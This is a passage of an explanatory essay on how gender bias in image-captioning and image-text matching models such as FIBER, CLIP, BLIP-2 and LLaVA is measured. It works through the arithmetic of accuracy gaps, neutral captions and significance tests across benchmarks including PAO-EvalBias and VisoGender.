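Suppose a matching model has to choose between the captions "a man who is a baker" and "a woman who is a baker" for 100 pictures of women and 100 of men. It chooses correctly for 95 of the women and 80 of the men. Because there are only two captions, it chooses "woman" for the other 20 men, which brings the total for "woman" to 115 of the 200 pictures.

To put this generally, let w be the share of the women's pictures for which the model chooses "woman", and m the share of the men's pictures for which it does the same. Then:

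accuracy on women = w

accuracy on men = 1 − m

gap = w − (1 − m) = w + m − 1

If there are equal numbers of men and women, the share of all pictures that get "woman" is (w + m) / 2, so:

gap = 2 × (share of "woman" − 0.5)

In the example, the gap is 2 × (0.575 − 0.5) = 0.15. This equals the share of pictures that get "woman" minus the share that get "man" (57.5% − 42.5%), so it measures a lean towards one of the two words.

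The difference w − m, which is 0.75 here, measures how well the model uses the picture, while the gap does not. A model that chose "woman" for 60% of the women and 55% of the men would have the same gap of 0.15, but its choice would barely depend on the person in the picture.

With unequal numbers of women and men, the gap still equals w + m − 1, but the raw count of "woman" captions no longer shows which gender the model favours. PAO-EvalBias has 40 female and 620 male mechanics. If the model chose "woman" at the same rate for each gender as it did with the bakers, it would do so for 38 of the women and 124 of the men. Only 25% of the pictures would be captioned "woman", but the gap would still be 0.15 towards "woman".

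A word can be labelled woman-biased even if the model doesn't associate it with women. For example, a model might lean towards "woman" by 0.15 for every word on the list, including "nurse", "mechanic" and "cat". With enough pictures, the test would label every word woman-biased, even though the words had made no difference. Some of the words that Qiu and colleagues list for CLIPScore don't fit the usual stereotypes. "Soldier", "gun" and "cigar" are listed as woman-biased, and "perfume" and "hugging" as man-biased.

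Subtracting the model's average gap over all words from the gap for a single word gets closer to that word's effect. If the average is 0.15 and "mechanic" has a gap of 0.05, the word is 0.10 closer to "man" than average, even though the model still leans towards "woman" for mechanics. This only helps if the word list is reasonably balanced between male and female associations. It also doesn't show whether the word or something else in the pictures caused the difference. Calling the result a stereotype would require comparing it with what people believe or with who actually does the job.

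### When a captioner can write "person"

The derivation assumes that a model that doesn't choose "woman" must choose "man". That holds for a model that chooses between two captions, but a captioning model can write a caption with no gender word. Qiu and colleagues tested FIBER's captions by searching them for gender words and comparing the errors on men and women, so the labels mean something slightly different for FIBER than for CLIPScore.

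Here is an invented set of captions for one job:

| Pictures | "woman" | "man" | "person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 men | 5 | 50 | 45 |

If accuracy means using the correct gender word, the captioner is right for 70% of the women and 50% of the men, so the job looks woman-biased by 20 percentage points. If it means avoiding the wrong gender word, which is how a gender error is normally defined, the captioner is right for 90% of the women and 95% of the men, so the job looks man-biased by 5 points. Counting the words gives 75 captions with "woman" and 60 with "man", a lean of 7.5 points towards "woman".

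The three results differ because the captioner wrote "person" more often for men. Writing n(women) and n(men) for the shares of neutral captions, the relations are:

gap in correct gender words = lean + ½ × (n(men) − n(women))

gap in avoided errors = lean − ½ × (n(men) − n(women))

In the example, half the difference in neutral captions is 12.5 points, and 7.5 + 12.5 = 20, while 7.5 − 12.5 = −5. All three measures agree only if the captioner produces neutral captions at the same rate for men and women. Studies should therefore report the rate of neutral captions for each gender along with the errors.

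The same thing happens with real models. Marin-Llobet and colleagues showed four chat models pictures of faceless workers and also had the models describe, in their own words, what each person was doing. Two Qwen models and InternVL almost never mentioned a gender. Qwen2-VL, for example, described all 60 hairdressers neutrally, even though it mostly answered "male" when it had to guess their gender. Counting gender words in the descriptions would have shown no lean.

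LLaVA, another of the four models, used a female word in 27% of its own descriptions of the hairdressers and a male word in 8%, but when it had to guess, it nearly always answered "male". The forced question shows a preference that a free caption may hide, but it doesn't always show what the model would have written if it had mentioned gender.

### Other ways to keep the comparison fair

PAO-EvalBias shows a man and a woman with the same job in two different photographs, so the background, clothes and lighting can differ too. Researchers have tried to keep more of these details constant. Zhang and colleagues altered photographs so that only the model's reading of gender changed. Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, generated nearly identical scenes with different people. Sathe, Jain and Sitaram (2024), in *A Unified Framework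 and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models*, replaced the people with robots.

| Test | What stays the same | What changes | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAO-EvalBias | the job, activity or object | the person and the rest of the photograph | a gender word |
| VL-Bias | the photograph, to a human eye | the gender the model assigns | a job or activity |
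| PAIRS (Fraser and Kiritchenko's set) | the scene, almost exactly | the person's perceived gender and skin colour | one of two jobs |
| Robot pictures | no visible gender | the job | a gender or "no preference" |

VL-Bias and PAIRS also test the reverse, whether a person's gender changes the job or activity a model names. PAO-EvalBias tests how accurately a model names a person's gender when given the job.

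#### Photographs with altered gender signals

Zhang and colleagues used VL-Bias, a dataset of about 24,000 image-text pairs for 52 activities and 13 occupations, to test ALBEF, TCL and ViLT, three models that fill in a blanked-out word. They first noticed that ordinary photographs are a poor basis for comparison, because when ALBEF completed "the woman is …" for various shopping pictures, the probability of "shopping" could vary more among pictures of women than between pictures of women and men.

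Their solution was to make tiny changes to the pixels of a photograph, calculated from the model's own internals, until the model switched its answer about who was in the picture from "woman" to "man". To a person, the photograph looks the same. They then measured how far the probability of the activity had moved:

bias = change in p(activity) / change in p(original gender)

Suppose the model gives "woman" a probability of 0.9 and "shopping" 0.30 before the alteration, and 0.1 and 0.22 after it. The bias is (0.22 − 0.30) / (0.1 − 0.9) = 0.10, and the positive sign means that the model links shopping to women. Dividing by the change in the probability of "woman" accounts for some alterations shifting the model's gender prediction more than others.

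The researchers could also change just the word "woman" in the sentence, or change both the sentence and the picture. These are the average sizes of the bias, ignoring direction, in percent:

| Model | Activities, both changed | Activities, picture only | Activities, word only | Occupations, both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 10.6 | 7.9 | 4.7 | 13.1 |
| TCL | 7.7 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 11.8 |
| ViLT | 11.0 | 10.4 | 2.2 | 14.3 |

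In all three models, changing the picture had more effect than changing the word. The wording of the sentence also mattered. For TCL and occupations, the figure ranged from 8.4 to 16.5 across four templates, so a result from a single template could be off by a factor of two. PAO-EvalBias has only one template for each type of word.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the results with human stereotypes. They asked 100 crowd workers to label each activity as male, female or neutral, and counted an activity as stereotyped only if at least 90 agreed. That left 19 activities, and the models mostly associated them with the same gender as the workers did. This agreement is better evidence of a stereotype than a significant gap alone.

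This method assumes that the alteration changes only gender, which may not hold. The alteration changes whatever makes the model answer "man", and that could include how the model processes clothes or handbags. The pictures are also altered separately for each model, so the models aren't tested on exactly the same images. Still, when a photograph looks unchanged, a visibly different background can't explain the link.

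The researchers also trained a model to give similar answers for the original and altered versions. Its bias on activities fell from 13.0% to 7.0%, and it matched images with texts almost as well as before. However, the test used the same kind of alteration as the training, so the improvement might be smaller on ordinary photographs of men and women.

#### The same scene with a different person

PAIRS has 200 images of 50 everyday scenes, which Fraser and Kiritchenko made with the image generator Midjourney in 2023. Each scene has four versions, one each with a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. In 20 of the scenes the person's job is ambiguous. For example, someone in scrubs could be a doctor or a nurse, and someone with a headset could be a systems administrator or a receptionist.

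Researchers asked four chat models questions such as "Is this person a doctor or a nurse?" and told them to choose only one. An answer scored +1 if it named the job with more men, −1 if it named the job with more women, and 0 if the model refused or named something else. Each model answered three times per picture, which gave 120 answers about men and 120 about women.

An unbiased model could refuse, or it could answer "doctor" every time because of something else in the scene. If it always answered "doctor", its average score might be well above zero, but it would be the same for men and women. Comparing the two averages therefore separates the effect of gender from a general preference for one job, which a woman-biased label in PAO-EvalBias doesn't do.

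All four models named the male-dominated job significantly more often for men than for women. They all tended to call men in scrubs doctors and women in scrubs nurses. Refusal rates were 14% or less and about equal for both genders, so refusals can't explain the difference.

The set has only 20 scenes, however, and each gives only six answers per gender and model. Fraser and Kiritchenko warn that results for single scenes aren't robust. The combined result is much stronger than the result for any one job. They also couldn't remove every small difference between the versions. Not all the pairs contrast a mostly male job with a mostly female one. One pairs construction workers, 3.5% of whom are women in the United States, with crossing guards, 48.6% of whom are women.

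Other researchers have since reused the images. *LVLM-Compress-Bench* (2025) applies the same scoring to compressed versions of chat models. In *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can recognise one female pilot correctly and still treat women as worse pilots in general. They instead asked models which gender does a job better "in our society" and offered answers such as "both" and "equal". Newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL-32B, still sometimes favoured one gender, and even when a model gave a fair answer, the underlying probabilities could be very uneven. Because this question asks for an opinion about men and women as groups, a model could answer it perfectly and still call a woman in scrubs a nurse when describing an image.

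#### Workers with no gender

Covering people with a box or blurring them produces pictures unlike those a model saw in training. Sathe and colleagues instead generated 1,016 pictures of humanoid robots doing typical job tasks, such as decorating a cake, each with a matching text. They asked chat models for the robot's gender, with the options "male", "female" and "no preference", where "no preference" is always the right answer.

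They also proposed a score for this. If f answers are "female", m are "male" and n are "no preference", out of N in total, then:

neutrality = (smaller of f and m + n) / (larger of f and m + N)

A model that always answers "no preference" scores 1, and one that always answers "male" scores 0. A model that splits its answers evenly between "male" and "female" scores 0.33. Using the simple difference between f and m would give that model a perfect score, even though it answers with a gender every time.

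Given only the job title and the picture, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, two commercial models from 2023, scored above 0.9. The open models did much worse. The published figures imply that LLaVA answered "male" for about 61% of the robots and "female" for 22%, while the closely related ViP-LLaVA answered "male" for 14% and "female" for 81%. Both models were given the same pictures, so the robots' supposedly masculine look can't fully explain the answers.

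The direction of GPT-4V's remaining bias is almost meaningless. It gave a gender for only about 50 of the 1,016 robots, and most of those answers were "male". When the prompt also described the task, it gave a gender for about 40, and most of those answers were "female".

LLaVA's answers leaned male much more consistently. When the task was described, they did so in all 22 occupation groups, including healthcare support, where about 85% of American workers are women. This looks more like a general bias toward "male" than a set of stereotypes about jobs.

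Sathe and colleagues also showed the models generated pictures of visible men and women. Given only the job, LLaVA got the gender right for 78% of the men and 99.7% of the women. This accuracy gap would class LLaVA as strongly woman-biased, although it chose "male" almost three times as often as "female" for the robots. LLaVA may have answered "no preference" for many of the other 22% of men, which would lower its accuracy on men without showing a lean towards "female".

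## What did the test find in FIBER?

FIBER used the wrong gender word in 6.3% of its captions for PAO-EvalBias and 1.4% of its captions for COCO. Qiu and colleagues also found a significant accuracy gap between men and women for 58.6% of the words on their list, but this is weaker evidence of stereotypes about particular jobs or objects than it first appears.

### Two networks with a gate between them

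*Coarse-to-Fine Vision-Language Pre-training with Fusion in the Backbone* (Dou, Kamath et al., 2022) introduced FIBER as a single model for many tasks that combine images and text. Zi-Yi Dou and Nanyun Peng worked on both FIBER and the later bias study.

FIBER combines an image network, Swin, with a text network, RoBERTa. Swin had already learned from pictures, and RoBERTa from text, before the researchers joined them. RoBERTa may therefore have linked some jobs to a gender before it received any information from a picture.

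Both networks work in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every word in the sentence, or for every patch of the picture, and updates it. Self-attention mixes in information from the rest of the same sentence or picture, while cross-attention mixes in information from the other network. The top six layers of both networks combine the two like this:

s = self-attention(x)

x′ = x + s + α × cross-attention(s, y)

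output = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

Here x is what the layer receives, y comes from the other network, and the feed-forward step is a small network that processes each word or patch separately. The gate is α, a number that FIBER learns during training. It starts at 0, so the two networks run independently at first, and the picture influences the text only once α moves away from 0.

Dou and colleagues trained small trial versions of FIBER, with and without the gate, to answer questions about pictures. Going from three layers of cross-attention to six lowered the score from 70.8 to 68.1 without the gate but raised it from 71.2 to 72.0 with it.

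When FIBER predicts the word after "A", cross-attention can draw on an apron or a stove as well as on a face. Training determines how much each one affects the prediction, so the design itself does not ensure that the gender word depends on the person.

### What FIBER learned from

The first stage of training used about 4 million images from COCO, Conceptual Captions, SBU Captions and Visual Genome. Qiu and colleagues describe the data as 10 million image-caption pairs, presumably because some images have several captions.

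FIBER was trained on three tasks with these pairs. In one, the gates are closed and FIBER learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors, much as CLIP does. In another, the gates are open and FIBER fills in hidden words, which make up 15% of the text. If the hidden word is "man" in "a man riding a motorcycle", FIBER can use the word "motorcycle" as a clue, as well as the rider in the image. In the third, FIBER predicts whether a caption belongs to an image. The wrong captions for this task are chosen more often if they resemble the right one, so a few probably differ from it in little more than the person's gender.

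The collections contain about a hundredth as many images as CLIP's training data, but FIBER trained on each image roughly 100 times on average. Training took 100,000 steps with 4,096 pairs each, or about 410 million pairs. Any regular association between a gender and an object therefore had many chances to affect the model. Dou and colleagues warned that FIBER could inherit societal biases from this data and advised careful filtering before practical use.

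### Writing captions and scoring matches

To turn FIBER into a captioner, Dou and colleagues kept cross-attention only from the image to the text. The image network processes the picture and passes its final output to the text network, which writes the caption one piece at a time. They trained this version for five rounds on COCO captions and generated captions with a beam search that kept five partial captions at each step.

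An extra round of training with a method called GOLD raised FIBER's CIDEr score on COCO from 128.4 to 133.6. The FIBER model in the bias study scored 128.6, so Qiu and colleagues probably tested the version without GOLD.

Setting α to 0 closes the gates and leaves two separate networks, whose output vectors give a matching score as in CLIP. Searching then takes much less computation. COCO's test set has 5,000 images and 25,000 captions, so FIBER needs 30,000 passes with the gates closed, one for each image and caption. With the gates open, it has to process every pairing separately. Dou and colleagues report this as 75 million passes, but 5,000 × 25,000 is 125 million.

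FIBER can also score matches with the gates open, using what it learned from judging whether captions belong to images. Given a COCO caption, it ranked the right image first 58.0% of the time with the gates closed and 59.0% with them open. Adding the two scores raised this to 69.7%.

| Use | Cross-attention | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Captioner | from image to text | a sentence |
| Matching model, gates closed | none | similarity of two vectors |
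| Matching model, gates open | in both directions | a judgement of whether image and text belong together |

The captioner and the matching model start from the same pre-trained network, but Dou and colleagues then trained them separately for captioning and matching. Closing the finished captioner's gates would therefore not produce the matching model in their results. Qiu and colleagues tested FIBER only as a captioner, so their figures don't show whether its matching scores have the same biases.

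### Counting the errors

Qiu and colleagues had FIBER caption the images in PAO-EvalBias. They searched the captions for gender words, using the method of Hendricks and colleagues, and compared these words with each image's gender label.

A word search doesn't identify the person a word refers to. Qiu and colleagues say that every image has one main character, but a dentist or hairdresser often appears with a client. If FIBER describes a picture of a male hairdresser as "a woman getting her hair cut", the search counts an error because the caption contains a female word and no male one, even though the caption may be true. Some of the 6.3% could come from captions like this, which would make "hairdresser" look linked to women because the customers are women.

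For COCO, Qiu and colleagues took the gender labels from the human captions and checked the results by hand, which should have removed most false alarms of this kind. FIBER's error rate of 1.4% matches the rate Hirota and colleagues reported for OSCAR and is far below the 2018 baseline captioner's 12.83%. These studies used different test images, but the gap with the 2018 model is large enough that newer captioners almost certainly make fewer gender errors on COCO.

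The confidence intervals indicate roughly how many captions are behind each rate. For COCO, the interval runs from 0.92% to 1.88%, which is about the width expected from 2,300 images with roughly 32 errors. A test set of 5,000 images could plausibly include 2,300 single-gender pictures.

The interval for PAO-EvalBias, 6.07% to 6.52%, is about as wide as one would expect from 46,000 captions, or half of the image set. Qiu and colleagues may have kept the other half for training, since they later trained FIBER further on PAO-EvalBias. If so, the typical word had about 100 test pictures of each gender instead of 200.

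### Why the rate is higher on PAO-EvalBias

Part of the difference between 1.4% and 6.3% could come from the mix of men and women. COCO has roughly three images of men for every image of a woman, according to Hendricks and colleagues, and captioners have tended to make more mistakes on women. But the mix can explain only a small part of the difference. An error rate of 1.4% means 14 errors in 1,000 COCO images, about 250 of which would show women. Even if all 14 errors were on women, the error rate would be 5.6% for women and zero for men, and a set with equal numbers of each would have an error rate of 2.8%.

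The rest must come from the pictures or the labels. FIBER learned to write captions from COCO, and it seems to do worse on other kinds of pictures. With GOLD training, it scored 133.6 on COCO, while BLIP, a captioner trained on 129 million images, scored 133.3. On NoCaps, which tests captions for objects that are new to a COCO-trained model, FIBER scored 92.8 and BLIP 109.6. PAO-EvalBias consists largely of pictures from web searches, many showing jobs that rarely appear in COCO's everyday scenes.

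COCO's labels also make the test easier. They depend on human captions, so a picture in which every annotator wrote "person" gets no label and drops out. In most of the remaining pictures, annotators found the gender clear or, as with the wheelie photograph, guessed it.

Training on some of the test images could also have lowered FIBER's error rates. This is unlikely to be a big problem for the COCO test, because Dou and colleagues excluded the validation and test images of their tasks from pre-training. The bias study's CIDEr score nearly matches theirs, which suggests that both used the same test images.

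It is less clear whether FIBER was trained on any of the images in PAO-EvalBias. The dataset includes photographs from COCO, and Qiu and colleagues don't say whether these came from COCO's training or test images. Some of the web pictures could also be in Conceptual Captions or SBU Captions, which contain captioned images from the web. FIBER would probably do better on a picture whose caption it had been trained on, so any overlap would make 6.3% an underestimate for new pictures.

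### A low error rate with gaps on most words

Suppose FIBER captions pictures of 200 female and 200 male bakers. It calls 20 of the women men and 5 of the men women:

error rate for women = 20 / 200 = 10%

error rate for men = 5 / 200 = 2.5%

overall error rate = 25 / 400 = 6.25%

accuracy gap = 97.5% − 90% = 7.5 percentage points

The overall error rate almost exactly matches the one Qiu and colleagues report, and the gap is significant. If the numbers were the same for every word, FIBER would be right nearly 94% of the time and most words would count as biased. The error rate averages over men and women, so it doesn't show how the errors divide between them.

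Much smaller gaps can also be significant. Suppose FIBER makes no mistakes on 200 pictures of men and four on 200 pictures of women. In the bootstrap test, only about 1.8% of resamples of the women leave out all four mistakes. More than 98% of the resampled gaps therefore favour men, and the test labels the word "man-biased", even though FIBER captioned 99% of the pictures without a mistake. Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with rare events, would require six mistakes.

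The gap needed for significance grows with the error rate. At an error rate of 6.3%, a word with 200 pictures of each gender needs a gap of about 5 points.

If a word has equal numbers of men and women, its gap can be at most twice its error rate, reached when all the errors are on one gender. With an overall error rate of 6.3%, the average gap over a balanced list can't exceed 12.6 points and could be much lower, though some words can have larger gaps. This limit assumes that neutral captions don't count as misses. If they do, the gaps could be wider without any change in the error rate.

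### Could the biased words be due to chance?

Readers can work out the number of biased words from the published percentages. The study's table of image counts lists 90 professions, and 54 out of 90 is exactly 60.0%. Including the 52 activities and 39 objects gives the reported overall figure of 58.6%, so FIBER's test probably covered 181 words.

| Type of word | Words | Share with a significant gap | Words with a gap | Expected by chance |
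|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professions | 90 | 60.0% | 54 | 4.5 |
| Activities | 52 | 57.7% | 30 | 2.6 |
| Objects | 39 | 56.4% | 22 | 2.0 |
| All | 181 | 58.6% | 106 | 9.1 |

Qiu and colleagues report no correction for testing so many words at once, but the 106 significant gaps are far more than the nine or so that chance would produce. Since 75 words had no significant gap, there can't be many more than 79 words without a real difference. At the 5% level, about four of those would show a significant gap by chance. The other hundred or so gaps are probably real.

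The missing correction matters more for claims about a particular job. Bonferroni's correction, the strictest common one, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.03% here. The gap for the invented bakers, 10% against 2.5%, has roughly a 0.2% chance of arising by accident, so it would no longer count as significant.

Qiu and colleagues take the higher figure for professions as a sign that job stereotypes are a greater challenge for captioners than those in the other two categories. The table gives little support for this, because if two more objects had a significant gap, the share for objects would be 61.5%, higher than for professions. The same is true of activities.

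### Many biased words, or one general bias?

Many of these gaps could come from a general tendency to favour the word "man". Earlier captioning models showed this tendency on COCO, the dataset from which FIBER learned to write captions.

Rough arithmetic shows how much such a lean could explain. A hypothetical captioner might mislabel 9.0% of women as men and 3.6% of men as women, whatever they are doing or holding, for an overall error rate of 6.3%. The true gap between the two error rates would be 5.4 points for every word, but the measured gap would vary because each word has a limited number of pictures. With 200 pictures of each gender per word, the gap would be significant for about 60% of the words. With 100 of each, error rates of 10.0% and 2.6% would give nearly the same result.

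This imaginary captioner doesn't link particular words to a gender, yet it reproduces both of FIBER's main figures. Like FIBER, it would also give similar shares for professions, activities and objects. So the two percentages alone can't show that FIBER associates, say, mechanics with men and nurses with women.

FIBER probably has some links of that kind, because COCO's captions strongly connect men with motorcycles and skateboards. The direction of the gaps would be better evidence than their number. A general bias towards "man" would make nearly all of the significant words man-biased, while separate links would produce many words biased in each direction, or gaps that differ by more than chance would explain. Qiu and colleagues list CLIPScore's biased words by direction, but for FIBER they show the directions only as coloured points in plots.

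With error rates for men and women on each word, researchers could distinguish a general bias from links between gender and particular words. Nobody seems to have published another bias test of FIBER since 2023, so these results still come from a single study.

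## Do matching scores show the same associations as captions?

In published tests, matching scores seem to show only some of the same associations as captions. Matching models link many jobs and objects to one gender, but which gender can change with the pictures and the question. For example, CLIP ranks women's faces far above men's for the query "nurse", yet "nurse" isn't among the words on which CLIPScore is significantly more accurate for one gender. No published study seems to have compared a captioner and a matching model with the same pre-training on the same question and pictures, so it is hard to say how much of any difference comes from writing captions instead of scoring them.

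### CLIPScore on PAO-EvalBias

Qiu and colleagues ran CLIPScore on the same image set as FIBER. They published a list of the biased words and the share of words with a significant accuracy gap, before and after removing 15 words with uneven picture counts.

| Type of word | Significant gap | Without the most uneven words | Listed as man-biased | Listed as woman-biased | Share implied by the lists |
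|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professions | 51.76% | 50.00% | 16 | 31 | 52% |
| Activities | 61.54% | 53.85% | 8 | 21 | 56% |
| Objects | 51.28% | 48.72% | 8 | 17 | 64% |
| All | 54.86% | 50.86% | 32 | 69 | 56% |

The lists don't match the percentages. For activities, 61.54% means 32 of 52, but the lists name only 29. For objects, 51.28% means 20 of 39, but the lists name 25. Activities have the highest share of gaps according to the percentages, but objects do according to the lists, so we can't safely say that CLIPScore has more trouble with one type of word than another. The totals are close enough that "a little over half" seems right.

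For a picture of a male nurse, CLIPScore gave the correct caption 0.6699 and the wrong one 0.7119. For a picture of a female chef, the scores were 0.6108 and 0.6294, which fits a wider pattern, since "chef" is on the man-biased list. "Nurse" is on neither list, although the set has 595 pictures of female nurses and 260 of male ones. If CLIPScore is right about 80% of the time, an accuracy gap of roughly 6 percentage points would have been enough to put the word on a list. Either the gap is smaller or the list is incomplete. The picture of the male nurse may simply be hard for CLIP to score.

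Many of the listed words fit familiar stereotypes. "Miner", "plumber", "electrician", "engineer" and "basketball" are man-biased, and "makeup artist", "secretary", "receptionist", "hairdresser" and "necklace" are woman-biased. But the woman-biased list also includes "soldier", "gun", "surgeon", "judge", "executive", "beer" and "tool". "Cook" leans towards women and "chef" towards men, though both work in kitchens.

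The lists suggest two effects. More than two thirds of the biased words lean towards women, so CLIP probably has a general preference for the word "woman" in these captions. That preference could explain "soldier" and "gun", but not the 32 man-biased words. Chance alone would produce only four or five of those, and a preference for "woman" would produce even fewer. So the gap in CLIPScore also depends on the word or on the pictures that go with it. FIBER's two published percentages are not enough to show this dependence.

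### Why 55% and 59% are hard to compare

FIBER's captions had a significant gap on 58.6% of the words, slightly more than CLIPScore, but these similar percentages do not show that the two are about equally biased.

CLIPScore rated either "man" or "woman" higher for every picture, unless the scores tied, while FIBER could write "person". The gap between genders needed to label a word biased probably differed too. With 200 pictures of each gender, a gap of about 5 points would be significant for FIBER because its error rate is low, while a model that is right 80% of the time would need a gap of about 8. A word with a gap of 6 points could therefore count as biased for FIBER and neutral for CLIPScore.

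FIBER and CLIP also learned from different data. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* compares 131 CLIP models with 55 architectures and 26 training sets. The training set was the strongest predictor of bias and the architecture made little difference, which fits the audit by Girrbach and colleagues. A difference between FIBER and CLIP might therefore come from their data and have little to do with captioning or matching.

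Two models could have the same percentage of biased words but be biased on different words. If each model's biased words were drawn at random from the list, the two models would still share about 58 of the 181 words. Qiu and colleagues don't list FIBER's biased words or report how many the two models share or how closely their gaps agree, so their study doesn't show whether captions and matching scores link the same jobs to the same gender.

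### VisoGender

The VisoGender test comes closer to a fair comparison because Hall and colleagues tested captioners and matching models on the same pictures with nearly the same question. They collected 690 photographs covering 23 occupations. Of these, 230 show one person with a typical object, such as a doctor with a stethoscope. The other 460 show a professional with another person, such as a doctor with a patient, and include five pictures of each occupation for every combination of genders.

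To keep this balance, the researchers dropped occupations for which they couldn't find enough pictures. For plumbers, they found fewer than five usable photographs of a woman with a male client. As a result, some of the jobs most strongly linked to one gender are missing.

The tests for matching models and captioners both force a choice between "his" and "her". A matching model scores "the doctor and his patient" and "the doctor and her patient", and the higher score counts as its answer. For a captioner, the answer is whichever of "his" and "her" has the higher probability as the next word.

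The table gives the results for CLIP, two public versions of it called OpenCLIP, and two captioners, BLIP-2 and GIT. The first OpenCLIP model was trained on 2 billion image-text pairs and the second on 400 million. Accuracy is a percentage, averaged over men and women. The gap is accuracy on men minus accuracy on women, in percentage points, so a negative gap means the model did better on women.

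| Model | One person: accuracy | Gap | Two people: accuracy | Gap | Two people, different genders: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92 | −14 | 57 | −27 | 36 | −35 |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion | 96 | −7 | 60 | −37 | 44 | −32 |
| OpenCLIP, 400 million | 84 | −27 | 64 | −29 | 46 | −33 |
| BLIP-2 | 92 | −9 | 76 | +7 | 60 | +9 |
| GIT | 96 | −7 | 72 | −27 | 48 | −47 |

Hall and colleagues conclude that captioners are generally less biased than matching models. They suggest that a captioner can predict the pronoun from the words just before it, whereas a matching model has to compress the whole sentence into one list of numbers. That may help explain why the captioners were more accurate with two people in the picture.

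There is much less evidence on bias. The study tests only two captioners, and with two people GIT has the same gap as CLIP. When the two people differ in gender, GIT's gap of 47 points is the largest in the study. With one person, both captioners have smaller gaps than CLIP, but the larger OpenCLIP model does as well as GIT. Only BLIP-2's results with two people clearly support the conclusion.

The matching models also don't all favor the same gender. SLIP and FILIP, both trained on about 15 million pairs, were more accurate on men by 14 and 36 points on images with two people. The two OpenCLIP models have the same architecture, but on images with one person, the gap is 7 points for the model trained on more data and 27 for the other. On images with two people, the model trained on more data has the larger gap.

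### When a second person is in the picture

The pictures of a man and a woman together are the hardest, because a model has to know which of them is the doctor. An accuracy below 50% is worse than a coin toss. Since there are only two possible answers, the published figures imply how often each model chose "her":

accuracy on men = average accuracy + gap / 2

accuracy on women = average accuracy − gap / 2

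For GIT, that gives 48 − 23.5 = 24.5% for men and 48 + 23.5 = 71.5% for women. The model scored "her" higher for about 72% of the female professionals and, wrongly, for about 76% of the male ones.

| Model | "Her" when the professional is a woman | "Her" when the professional is a man |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54% | 82% |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion | 60% | 72% |
| GIT | 72% | 76% |
| BLIP-2 | 56% | 36% |

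A model that always chose the right pronoun would have 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. GIT's choice of pronoun barely depended on whether a man or a woman was doing the job. CLIP chose "her" more often when the woman was the client or patient than when she was the professional. Of these models, only BLIP-2 chose "her" more often for female professionals than for male ones.

CLIP and GIT, then, probably show a large gap in these pictures because they tend to choose "her" when a woman is visible and confuse who is who. The gap is weak evidence of whether they link engineering to men. Darur, Gouravarapu and colleagues (2024) argue more generally, in *Improving Bias Metrics in Vision-Language Models by Addressing Inherent Model Disabilities*, that a weakness such as poor spatial reasoning can distort accuracy-based tests of bias. The pictures of one person avoid this problem, and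 in them the captioners and the better matching models have fairly similar gaps.

The small number of pictures adds uncertainty. The one-person set has 115 men and 115 women, which gives CLIP's 14-point gap a margin of error of about 7 points, so its difference from BLIP-2's 9-point gap could easily be chance. BLIP-2's 7-point lean towards men with two people could easily be chance too, because its margin of error is about 8 points.

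Hall and colleagues argue that the set is large enough because their results hardly changed when they kept only one picture in five. They report that CLIP's one-person gap then varied with a standard deviation of 1 point. This seems too small, because keeping one picture per occupation leaves only 23 men and 23 women, so a single extra mistake shifts the gap by more than 4 points. A deviation of 1 point would fit better if they had kept four pictures in five.

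### Do the gaps follow the real job market?

Hall and colleagues also compared each occupation's gap with the share of US workers in that job who are men. BLIP-2 was better at recognising men in mostly male jobs, such as engineering, and women in mostly female ones. CLIP's gaps showed no such pattern.

With two people, BLIP-2 has a smaller overall gap than CLIP, but its remaining errors look more like job stereotypes, while CLIP's gap seems mostly unrelated to who does the job. This makes it harder to claim that captioners are less biased.

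The link for BLIP-2 isn't strong, however. It is clearest in pictures of a female professional with a male client, where accuracy fell as the share of men in the job rose (correlation −0.53). Hall and colleagues call the correlations with accuracy not significant. With 23 occupations, a correlation this strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, which normally counts as significant. But they ran eight such tests, four for each model, and the result narrowly misses the threshold after a strict correction for that number, so it is worth retesting with more pictures.

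Results for individual jobs are even less dependable. CLIP's largest gaps in VisoGender were for accountants, architects, engineers and painters, and they seem to favour women, as most of its gaps do. On PAO-EvalBias, "architect" and "engineer" are among the words for which CLIPScore is more accurate on men. Both tests make CLIP choose between a male and a female sentence, and they probably used the same version of the model. Differences in the photographs and the wording ("his" and "her" in one, "a man" and "a woman" in the other) were apparently enough to reverse the result.

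### Searching with a neutral sentence

In VisoGender's search test, a matching model gets 20 two-person pictures for each occupation, half with a male professional and half with a female one. It ranks them by how well they fit a neutral sentence such as "the doctor and their patient". Each top result counts as +1 if the professional is a man and −1 if the professional is a woman. The score is the average, so 0 means the top results include equal numbers of male and female professionals.

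CLIP scored 0.16 for the top ten, so about 58% of the professionals it returned were men. Its results leaned towards men in 15 of the 23 occupations. The other models scored between 0.00 and 0.15. Hall and colleagues describe all the models as leaning towards men, but SLIP's top ten were evenly split. Its top five leaned towards women when the sentence began with the client ("the patient and their doctor").

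The researchers labelled the pictures "his" and "her" at random 3,000 times to see what chance would produce. The average score across occupations varied around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so CLIP's 0.16 is very unlikely to be due to chance, while FILIP's 0.03 could easily be.

The same check weakens any claim about particular jobs. CLIP's scores for single occupations had a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.23 for random labels, so they differed no more than chance would produce with 20 pictures each. CLIP showed only a modest general tendency to return men, whatever the job. Its scores rose slightly with the share of men in the American workforce, but not significantly.

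An invented example shows how CLIP can lean towards "her" when it chooses a pronoun and towards men when it searches:

| Picture | "his" | "her" | "their" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a male doctor | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| a female doctor | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

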